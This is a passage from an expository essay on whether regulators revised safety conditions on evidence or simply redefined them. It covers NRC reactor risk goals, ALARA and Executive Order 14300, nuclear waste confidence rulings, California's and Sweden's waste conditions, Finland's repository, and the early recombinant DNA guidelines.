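Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and judged the risk to be lower than those from fires, dam failures and air crashes. Critics said the team had missed many ways an accident could happen and that the study's summary claimed more than the data supported. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The Three Mile Island accident two months later raised the study's reputation again, because Rasmussen had ranked small leaks and human error among the main dangers.

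In August 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risks its neighbours already run, as follows:

| | Prompt death from a reactor accident | Death from cancer caused by the plant |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Average person within 1 mile | Population within 10 miles |
| Existing risk per year | About 5 in 10,000, from all other accidents | About 2 in 1,000, from all other causes |
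| 0.1 per cent of that | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |

If 50,000 people live within ten miles of the plant, about 100 of them die of cancer each year anyway, and the goal allows it to cause one more death every ten years.

Nobody can directly observe risks this small, so NRC staff use substitute targets. The main one is that a reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, which for a fleet of 100 reactors means at most one damaged core a century. Worldwide, power reactors have had five major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Walker and Wellock cite an NRC review of risk estimates from the 1980s, which found that the true risk of a core melt could be ten times higher or lower than estimated.

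The goals also leave out harms such as displacement. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes, but it did not breach the first goal in the sense that radiation killed nobody promptly. The NRC also does not enforce the goals as conditions of a licence. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what that means, but may do so when it asks for anything more.

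### How low should a dose be?

Radiation rules have to deal with doses too small for anyone to see their effects. The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small:

added risk = k × dose

The NRC's figures imply that each rem, the unit of dose in American rules, adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, or a hundredth of a rem. Someone who received that dose from a nuclear plant every year for 70 years would get 0.7 rem in total, which would add about 4 in 10,000 to their risk.

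About 2,000 in every 10,000 Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a study would need a very large number of people to detect the extra four. Cells can also repair some damage, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the model predicts. But nobody has found a dose below which the risk disappears. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes two large studies of radiation workers that have so far found some cancers rising roughly in line with dose, even at low levels.

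If every dose carries some risk, so do doses below the legal limit. Since the 1970s American regulators have therefore required plants, hospitals and laboratories to stay under the limits and also to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The word "reasonably" allows for cost. The NRC has valued avoiding one *person-rem*, a rem received by one person or shared among several, at $5,200. At the risk per rem given above, that is roughly $10 million per death avoided. A shield that saves a repair crew three person-rem would be worth buying for up to $15,600.

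The principle that radiation doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) has affected where the NRC set its dose limits. In 1991 the NRC cut the limit for the public from 500 millirem a year to 100. It left the limit for workers at 5 rem a year, although international advisers had lowered their recommended limit to an average of 2 rem. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the NRC later found that matching that limit was not worth the expense because workers were already receiving less.

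Loosening these rules was politically difficult. In 1990 the NRC proposed exempting some materials that would expose nobody to more than 1 millirem a year. Citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the idea. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model and ALARA. In response to complaints about cost, it said that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

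### Did strict rules cost lives?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the rules have been too strict for decades. They argue that regulators kept coal plants open by making reactors expensive, and that coal kills far more people. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Markandya and Wilkinson estimated from European data that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal instead would kill about 200 people annually.

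The death rate for nuclear power depends on how many deaths one attributes to Chernobyl, but not enough to change the ranking. The World Health Organization has projected between 4,000 and 9,000 eventual deaths. Even 30,000, spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors have produced, would add only 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour. Coal plants with modern filters kill fewer people than the European average of those years, but still many more than reactors do.

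There is also some direct evidence that closing reactors for safety can harm people. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants in 1985, after the NRC stepped up its inspections. *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health* (Severnini 2017) found that the authority burned more coal instead, and that birth weights fell where pollution rose most. But those plants had serious safety problems, and the study doesn't assess what would have happened had they kept running.

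It is harder to determine how much safety rules added to the cost of building reactors. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, cost about $220 per kilowatt of capacity, and Seabrook, licensed thirty years later, cost about $5,200. General prices rose a bit more than fourfold over that period, so the real increase was about fivefold. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen mainly blamed rules that changed during construction. He reported that during the 1970s new requirements increased the steel in a plant by 41 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent. Builders also had to tear out finished work and pay interest during the delays.

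Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), probably the most careful study of the question. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. Builders had also become much less productive. Regulation may still have caused some of the indirect costs, because inspections and redesigns need engineers and supervisors.

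In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that construction costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly. Their figures exclude interest during construction, which adds more to the cost of slow projects. South Korea's record has also looked worse since 2012, when its nuclear operator admitted that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

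American utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and had already begun cancelling earlier ones as growth in electricity demand slowed. The rules that followed the accident therefore cannot have ended the nuclear boom, though stricter rules did add substantially to the cost of plants already under construction. The AEC's decision to let companies build first and settle safety questions later was partly to blame, because moving a pipe in a half-finished reactor costs much more than moving it on a drawing.

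### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. He wanted to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, which it said lacked a "sound scientific basis". Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

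The Energy Department acted first, removing ALARA from its own rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking, according to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026). Those rules cover the department's reactors and private test reactors in its pilot programme. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier for companies to use data from such projects in commercial licence applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements.

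In its radiation proposal, published in July 2026, the NRC did not accept the order's view of the science. It called the linear model the most appropriate one available and found no scientific agreement on a safe threshold. It cited a 2020 review which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem a worker may receive each year. The proposal would keep the general dose limits but remove the ALARA requirement.

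In its place the NRC proposed a "graded approach", in which a plant would have to take set precautions as doses rise. At 100 millirem a year, for example, workers would need radiation training, and at 500 the plant would have to monitor them individually. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed under the limit. A plant would have to consider corrective action if its radioactive releases gave an imaginary person living at its fence a calculated dose of 25 millirem a year, up from 10. A plant that exceeded 25 could propose a higher level for itself, below 100, if it showed that reducing its releases would cost too much.

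### Clearer rules or weaker ones?

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC (2026) announcement, "What we're eliminating is unnecessary ambiguity." His argument has some merit. The proposal describes companies spending far more to avoid a dose than the NRC's own figure would justify, because nobody could tell them when to stop. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, approves of ALARA but told Nuclear News that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. Too much caution can also be dangerous. Kathryn Higley, who heads the country's radiation protection council, told McDermott that a worker in a respirator and full protective clothing may be in more danger from heat than from a low dose of radiation.

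It is less clear why the NRC had to drop ALARA. It could have kept the duty and written the $5,200 figure into it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected it to define "reasonable" in a similar way. The NRC anticipated this objection and said that a clarification would not have solved the problem for long. The estimated savings are also small. The NRC estimated that the whole industry would save $9.53 million a year, or at most about $100,000 for each large reactor. Designers of new reactors might save more, for instance by installing less shielding, but the NRC could not quantify every benefit.

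The worker limit is a stronger reason for concern. The NRC had declined to lower the limit to the international level because actual doses were already well below it, partly because of ALARA. The NRC now proposes to remove ALARA and keep the higher limit. Higley suggested that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA is removed. The NRC expects doses to stay low anyway, because work in more radioactive areas is slow and expensive. That seems likely for existing plants, which can keep their current programmes, but less certain for companies designing new ones.

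The possible harm to neighbours is also modest. An increase from 10 to 25 millirem a year would raise the lifetime risk for the hypothetical person at the fence from about 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, and most real people live farther away. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) quoted an NRC official as saying that plants would still have to record their releases "down to zero".

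Between rejecting the petitions in 2021 and making its proposal in 2026, the NRC found no new evidence that low doses were less harmful. It said its earlier description of ALARA was still true. The new factors were the president's order and what the proposal called an urgent need for energy, including for artificial intelligence. Experience with how companies apply a rule is a legitimate reason to rewrite it, but it is not evidence about the hazard. If the NRC adopts the proposal as written, it will have *dropped* ALARA but kept the basic dose limits.

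The NRC had apparently not issued a final rule by early December, after the order's 18 months had run out, although it said in July that it expected to finish within months. The public had until 31 August to comment, and Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more time. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked the NRC what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed.

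### The advisory committee

In November 2026 the NRC also issued a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that objected to the Lagoona Beach reactor in 1956. The committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

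The NRC's reactor review committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend a plant's licence. The NRC expects 85 such applications. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, welcomes the change as the end of a bottleneck, though by the NRC's figures each review takes only 87.5 hours and costs $23,000 in travel. NRC staff will still check each application, and Congress never required the committee to review them.

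A larger loss may be the committee's freedom to start general studies without the commissioners' approval. In the 1960s its members pressed the AEC to study whether a melted core could breach containment. They could still raise such a question while reviewing a new design, but they would find it harder to pursue a problem shared by reactors already running.

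## What became of the condition that nuclear waste must have a disposal site?

Nuclear fuel spends four to six years in a reactor. It comes out radioactive enough to kill someone standing beside it within minutes, and it stays dangerous for thousands of years. Operators cool this *spent fuel* in deep pools for at least five years, after which they can seal it in *dry casks* of steel and concrete. Experts broadly agree that it should end up in a *geological repository*, a network of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock. In the 1970s no country had one for spent fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the state of California and the Swedish parliament each made new reactors conditional on a solution for the waste, but their conditions differed greatly.

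### The NRC's "waste confidence"

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop issuing operating licences until it had determined whether anyone could dispose of reactor waste without undue risk. The NRC refused in 1977. But it said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence that the wastes "can and will in due course be disposed of safely", according to its *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014). The NRC had set this condition for itself and would judge whether it was met, and utilities applying for a licence did not have to prove anything about disposal.

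The owners of the Vermont Yankee plant and the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota wanted to pack more spent fuel into the plants' pools, and opponents went to court. In *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979), a federal appeals court let both plants go ahead, but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider whether the fuel could go somewhere else by the time the plants' licences expired, in 2007 and 2009, and if not, whether it could safely stay where it was.

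The NRC answered in August 1984 with five findings, known as the Waste Confidence Decision. It found "reasonable assurance" that a repository was technically feasible and that at least one would be available by 2007–09, the years the court had asked about. It also found that fuel could stay at a plant safely for at least 30 years after the licence expired. The NRC relied heavily on the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set a programme for building repositories. Public interest groups objected that the Act was too ambiguous to support any date. In the decision, reprinted in *NRC Waste Confidence Positions*, the NRC conceded that its conclusions were "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review them at least every five years.

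The NRC wrote the findings into a general rule, so opponents of a particular plant could no longer argue during its licensing about what would happen to its waste in the long run.

### Yucca Mountain

Under the 1982 Act the Energy Department had to find a site and build the repository. Utilities paid a levy of a tenth of a cent on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or about $8 million a year for a large reactor. In return the department agreed to start taking their spent fuel in January 1998. It cut nine candidate sites to three, as the blog MasterResource recounts, but in 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate.

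The department applied to build there in June 2008. By then it was ten years late in collecting any fuel. Nevada objected strenuously, and Barack Obama supported the state during that year's election campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2009). In 2010 his Energy Department asked to withdraw the application. In a statement quoted by Power Magazine, it specified a withdrawal "with prejudice", which would have prevented it from applying again.

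The Department of Energy did not base the withdrawal on a safety finding. Energy Secretary Steven Chu said that Yucca Mountain was not a workable option, which was a fair judgment of its political prospects. A court later ordered the NRC to resume its review. In 2014 the agency's staff concluded that the repository would meet the radiation standards after closure, although the department still lacked some of the land and water rights. Nevada disputed the science, but its objections never got a full hearing.

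The Blue Ribbon Commission, which the Obama administration set up to reconsider how to handle nuclear waste, urged the government to resume work promptly on one or more repositories. The United States still has no disposal site. It has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

### From a date to "when necessary"

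The NRC twice changed its forecast of when a disposal site would be available before a court struck the forecast down. The NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision Review* (1990) moved the expected date back by up to 18 years, leaving time to develop another site if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable. In December 2010, after the Energy Department had given up on Yucca Mountain, the NRC removed the date.

| Year | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay in storage | What had happened |
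|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | "in due course" | No figure | The NRDC had asked for a halt to operating licences |
| 1984 | "by the years 2007–2009" | At least 30 years after the licence expires | Congress had set up a repository programme |
| 1990 | "within the first quarter of the twenty-first century" | At least 30 years after the licence expires, counting any renewal | Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain, and the programme was running late |
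| 2010 | "when necessary" | At least 60 years after the licence expires, counting any renewal | The Energy Department had moved to withdraw its application |
| 2014 | No date in the rule | No limit in the rule, and a supporting study that covers indefinite storage | A court had struck down the 2010 findings |

The storage periods grew by more than the table suggests. Under the 1984 finding, a plant with a 40-year licence could keep fuel on its site until 70 years after it opened. Under the 2010 finding, a plant that had its 40-year licence renewed for 20 years could keep fuel there until 120 years after it opened.

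Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, which lives beside the Minnesota plant, challenged the 2010 version and won. The D.C. Circuit based its ruling, *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The judges reasoned that an agency may ignore a bad outcome only if it is "remote and speculative", and that "reasonable assurance" of a repository fell far short of showing that the failure to build one was that unlikely. The NRC therefore had to work out what would happen if nobody ever built one. The judges added that the NRC "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository", and found that it had not properly examined leaks and fires in the storage pools.

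Geoff Fettus, who argued the case for the environmental groups, called the ruling "a game changer" in the NRDC's *Major Court Ruling Forces Nuclear Waste Disposal Review*. For two years from August 2012, the NRC issued no final licences that depended on the findings, though its staff kept reviewing applications. No running reactor had to close, because a plant that applies for renewal early enough may keep operating on its old licence until the NRC decides.

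The NRC then did the study. In its 2014 rule, it no longer predicted a repository and instead adopted the study's conclusions about the effects of storing fuel for as long as necessary, including for ever. The study assumed that someone would replace the dry casks every hundred years and that institutions able to look after them would last indefinitely. The NRC acknowledged that a collapse of those institutions would be "catastrophic" but judged it unlikely. The rule took effect in October 2014, and the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania got a 20-year extension the same week (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*). In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the new rule and told the objectors to take their disagreement with the policy to Congress.

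### Revision or redefinition?

The NRC could defend the longer storage periods as *revised on evidence*, because dry casks had deteriorated slowly and a repository is less urgent if fuel stays safe in a cask for longer. The 2012 ruling weakens this defence for the pools, which still held most of the fuel.

The change from a date to "when necessary" is harder to defend. The 1990 forecast would have failed at the end of 2025, but nobody could show that the 2010 forecast was wrong until storage became unsafe, long after the reactors had closed. The NRC correctly pointed out that no law required a date and that it had used similar language since 1977, which would make the dated forecasts of 1984 and 1990 the exception. But it removed the date just after the government had abandoned its only site, when a new date would have been hardest to set. It had learned nothing that made a repository less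 necessary, and plants could go on getting licences as before. The 2010 change therefore fits *redefined*.

By 2014 the NRC had in effect dropped the condition. It still said that a repository was feasible and would be available, but its rule no longer made licences depend on that. In *Introspective Examination of the Issues Associated with the Nuclear Waste Disposal Confidence*, Vieth and Voegele put much of the blame on the White House, the Energy Department and the NRC itself for their decisions after January 2009. Vieth had once managed the Yucca Mountain project. The government's change of course explains why the old forecast failed. But under its 1977 policy the NRC should have stopped licensing when it lost confidence, and it stopped only when a court forced it to.

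### California's ban

California's legislature passed its waste-disposal law in 1976, shortly before voters rejected a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power more severely. The law bars new reactors until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level waste, but it doesn't require a repository to be open. A similar condition covers plants for reprocessing used fuel. The law exempted some plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon.

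Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court agreed with them about safety but unanimously upheld California's law. Many people supported the law for safety reasons, but it survived because California defended it on economic grounds. The state said that a reactor with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut early and leave customers to pay for it, and states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and could afford it. Justice Byron White saw little point in asking what the legislators had wanted, because a state could stop reactors on economic grounds anyway.

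No company has started building a reactor in California since, but this is limited evidence of the law's strength. Utilities across the United States stopped ordering reactors after 1978, so for decades California gave up little by keeping its ban.

California legislators have begun to reconsider the ban. In February 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill, AB 2647, to exempt reactor designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) links the proposal to the state's climate targets and to rising demand for electricity from artificial intelligence. In April legislators replaced the exemption with a study of what advanced reactors could contribute. They passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. According to CalMatters (2026), the Energy Commission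 must finish the study by 1 January 2028. The ban remains in force unless the legislature acts.

Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers are now much less worried about storing spent fuel than about reaching their clean energy goals. The country still has no approved means of disposal. If California lifted its ban because of climate change, which may well be a good reason, it would be dropping its condition rather than revising it based on evidence about waste.

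### Sweden's "absolutely safe"

Sweden's Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power, took office in 1976 in a coalition with two parties that supported it. Despite their disagreement, the three parties set Sweden's condition by passing the Stipulation Act in April 1977, as *Model or Muddle?* describes. Six reactors were already running, according to Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, and the law did not apply to them. Two more, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, were nearly finished.

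The owner of a new reactor needed the government's permission to load fuel. One way to get it was to produce a contract for reprocessing the spent fuel and show "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the resulting waste was possible, as SKB, the industry's waste company, translated the law. The other was to show the same for spent fuel that had not been reprocessed. Read literally, "absolutely safe" would have permanently banned new reactors from loading fuel, since nobody can prove that buried waste will never harm anyone. A parliamentary committee said it did not intend so draconian a reading, but the law set no numerical limit instead.

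In December 1976, before the Act passed, the utilities started a joint project known by its Swedish initials as KBS. According to *Swedish nuclear waste efforts*, it cost $15 million, involved 450 experts and 70 institutions, and produced 120 technical reports. The project published a plan for reprocessed waste in November 1977 and one for untreated fuel a year later. The engineers proposed several barriers, so that safety would not depend on any one of them. They would seal the waste in metal canisters, pack clay around these to keep water out, and bury them about 500 metres down in granite.

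The State Power Board used the reprocessing plan to apply for permission to fuel Ringhals 3. It also submitted contracts with a French state company (Johansson, 1978, *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*). In October 1978 the government found the case convincing except on where the waste would go, because the utilities had not shown that Sweden had a large enough body of suitable rock. Prime Minister Thorbjörn Fälldin, the Centre Party's leader, resigned as his coalition split over nuclear power. The utilities drilled more boreholes at Sternö, on the south coast. In March 1979 the nuclear inspectorate accepted the results, although most of the geologists it had consulted were unconvinced. Both reactors started in 1980, after a national referendum.

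The utilities met the condition only in the sense that officials accepted a credible plan as proof of absolute safety. By the standard set out earlier, the condition was closer to *redefined* than *honoured*, though parliament had signalled this looser reading from the start. In 1984 parliament replaced the Act with a law that no longer required absolute safety.

Still, the plan led to a repository project. The later law made reactor owners responsible for disposal and required them to submit their research for regular review. SKB developed the second KBS plan into KBS-3, a design that uses copper canisters, and spent decades looking for a site. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, which is far from Sternö. A Swedish environmental court asked in 2018 for better evidence that the copper would resist corrosion, and the government approved the project in 2022. Construction began in January 2025, according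 to Joule Post, but SKB does not expect to bury any fuel before the late 2030s.

### Finland's repository

On 22 October 2026 Finland's government gave the waste company Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, although the country had never made its reactors wait for an "absolutely safe" disposal plan. Construction had begun 22 years earlier (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). The repository, Onkalo, lies more than 400 metres under the island of Olkiluoto and uses the Swedish KBS-3 design. It has room for 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters.

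The ministry wanted the Finnish regulator, STUK, to give its opinion on the repository's operating licence by the end of 2023, but extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The government could not grant the licence without a favourable opinion, which STUK gave in August. By then the regulator and its outside experts had put more than 250 person-years of work into the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

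Posiva is still not allowed to bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the finished facility. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has given no detailed schedule. Within ten years, Posiva must give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety. It plans to bury fuel until the 2120s. It will then seal the tunnels, and the state will take over responsibility.

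### Why the results differed

The Swedish utilities had two nearly finished reactors that they could not use until they supplied the required proof, which they could produce themselves. A $15 million study cost little compared with an idle power station. The timing, unusually, favoured the public, because the companies responsible for the proof lost money by delaying it. But it also put pressure on the government to accept the proof, and the doubts about Sternö suggest that the government may have done so too easily.

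In the United States, the Energy Department had to build the repository, but only the utilities needed reactor licences. The department therefore lost no reactors when it missed its 1998 deadline. The utilities sued it for breach of contract, and taxpayers have since paid them more than $10 billion for storing fuel. The NRC could have put pressure on everyone by refusing licences, but that would have hurt utilities that had paid their levy and done nothing wrong. Objectors who wanted to stop licensing had to persuade a court that the NRC's confidence about waste disposal was unreasonable, and judges usually defer to an agency on technical predictions. The objectors won in 2012 because of a gap in the NRC's analysis, which the agency could fill with a longer study.

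California reversed the burden of proof. Nobody may build a nuclear plant there unless the state's Energy Commission makes a positive finding on waste disposal. The ban is durable because nobody has to win a lawsuit to keep it in place. But it has done little to get a repository built, because the state has no power over the federal programme and a company that wants to build in California cannot grant itself the federal approval that the finding requires.

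The pro-nuclear Heritage Foundation's *Obama Administration* also argues that linking reactor licences to Yucca Mountain gave opponents a way to stop new reactors by stopping the repository. Whenever a condition depends on a third party, people who want the technology to fail have a reason to keep its safety problem unsolved. Sweden's law was less exposed to this risk because it required only a convincing plan, so reactors could be fuelled before the repository was built.

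Finland's success suggests that a ban on fuelling reactors matters less than making their owners responsible for the waste. Posiva belongs to Teollisuuden Voima and Fortum, the two utilities whose waste it will bury, and according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), they are responsible for its finances. Finnish law bans imports of nuclear waste, so the repository will hold only a modest amount. The utilities also found a willing municipality, Eurajoki, which already had reactors and could have vetoed the plan. Nevada had no reactors, and its objection did not stop the repository planned there until a president took its side. But the Finns borrowed a design that Swedish utilities had begun because Sweden's law might otherwise have kept them from starting their reactors, so that law deserves some of the credit for Onkalo.

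## Were the recombinant DNA rules relaxed because the evidence changed?

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of America's biomedical research, set strict safety conditions for recombinant DNA research, and by 1982 it had lifted most of them. NIH officials say they did so because they had found the hazard to be smaller than they feared, which was seldom why American nuclear regulators loosened a rule. Many biologists regard this as a model of how to revise a rule, but some historians and sociologists think that scientists and companies wanted the rules gone and made too much of fairly weak evidence.

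### What the biologists feared

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, outside their main chromosome. In a typical recombinant DNA experiment, a biologist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA from another organism, such as a frog, so that the pieces join. The biologist then puts the new loop into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. This is how biologists *clone* a gene. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, while the bacterium already has thousands.

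Much of the worry was about the bacterium most laboratories used, *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), because other strains of it live in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might become dangerous and escape. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), Berg called off the experiment in early 1972. Peterson quotes the microbiologist Norman Zinder, who recalled that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual precautions against infecting themselves.

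In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned frog DNA in *E. coli* with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Their method was easy enough for many laboratories to copy. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signers admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

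Scientists appear to have kept the pause without exception, according to both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it was fairly easy to keep, although several signers gave up work of their own.

The pause did not interrupt commercial plans. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the letter. The patent rested on the work of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Stanford argued that owning the patent would help it control how people used the technique, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

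### What Asilomar decided and left out

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The participants thought three kinds of experiment were too dangerous for any existing laboratory: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made something harmful.

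Nobody had yet measured the hazards when the conference ended the pause. It relied instead on the letter's other ground for ending it, that scientists could stop the molecules from spreading. They could not yet fully do this, because it depended on specially weakened bacteria that nobody had finished building. But the conference's statement required such bacteria for the riskier experiments, so those had to wait.

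The participants also wrote that standards of protection "should be greater at the beginning" and that scientists should move each experiment up or down the scale as they learned more. They agreed to revise the condition in this way before anyone knew what the evidence would show, which makes the later changes easier to defend than if NIH had considered revision only once the rules became inconvenient.

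The organisers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. Yi describes critics who objected to this narrow focus on technical risk and to the absence of people the technology might affect. One participant later complained that the conference had done little about big business's influence on universities. Some scientists thought even the technical restrictions went too far. Grace writes that Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' final document, although Cohen and Watson had signed the letter asking for the pause.

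### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after Asilomar ended. Its 14 original members were all scientists. They spent most of a year turning the conference's scheme into detailed guidelines, and were dismayed when the new NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations.

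The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. *Physical containment* had four levels. P1 required the ordinary care taken in a hospital laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. P3 laboratories had to keep air flowing inwards, and scientists in P4 laboratories worked through gloves attached to airtight cabinets.

*Biological containment* depended on the bacterium and on whatever carried the foreign DNA into it, such as a plasmid. The lowest level, EK1, used an ordinary laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12. This strain doesn't normally settle in the gut, but it can survive passing through and might transfer its plasmid to a hardier bacterium on the way. The guidelines therefore required plasmids that could not transfer themselves. For such a plasmid to escape, K-12 would first have to pick up a second plasmid that allowed mating. For EK2, scientists had to weaken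 the bacterium or its plasmid until no more than about one copy in 100 million of a test gene survived outside the laboratory. For EK3, they had to confirm this in animals, including humans or other primates.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists six classes of experiment that NIH banned. They included the three from Asilomar, though the committee could make exceptions to one of these, the ten-litre limit. The other three were making plant diseases worse, releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, and giving microbes drug resistance that might make a treatment ineffective. NIH was to review the guidelines at least once a year and lower the requirements only when it had "substantial relevant information".

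The guidelines bound NIH-funded scientists but not private companies. Other federal agencies soon adopted them too. A scientist who broke them could lose government money, a serious penalty for a university biologist. NIH both decided whether experiments were safe enough and paid for much of the research, a role similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. NIH's position was less awkward in one respect, because postponing a cloning experiment did not leave a power station idle, as the Commission's delays could.

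### Cloning human DNA, 1976 to 1982

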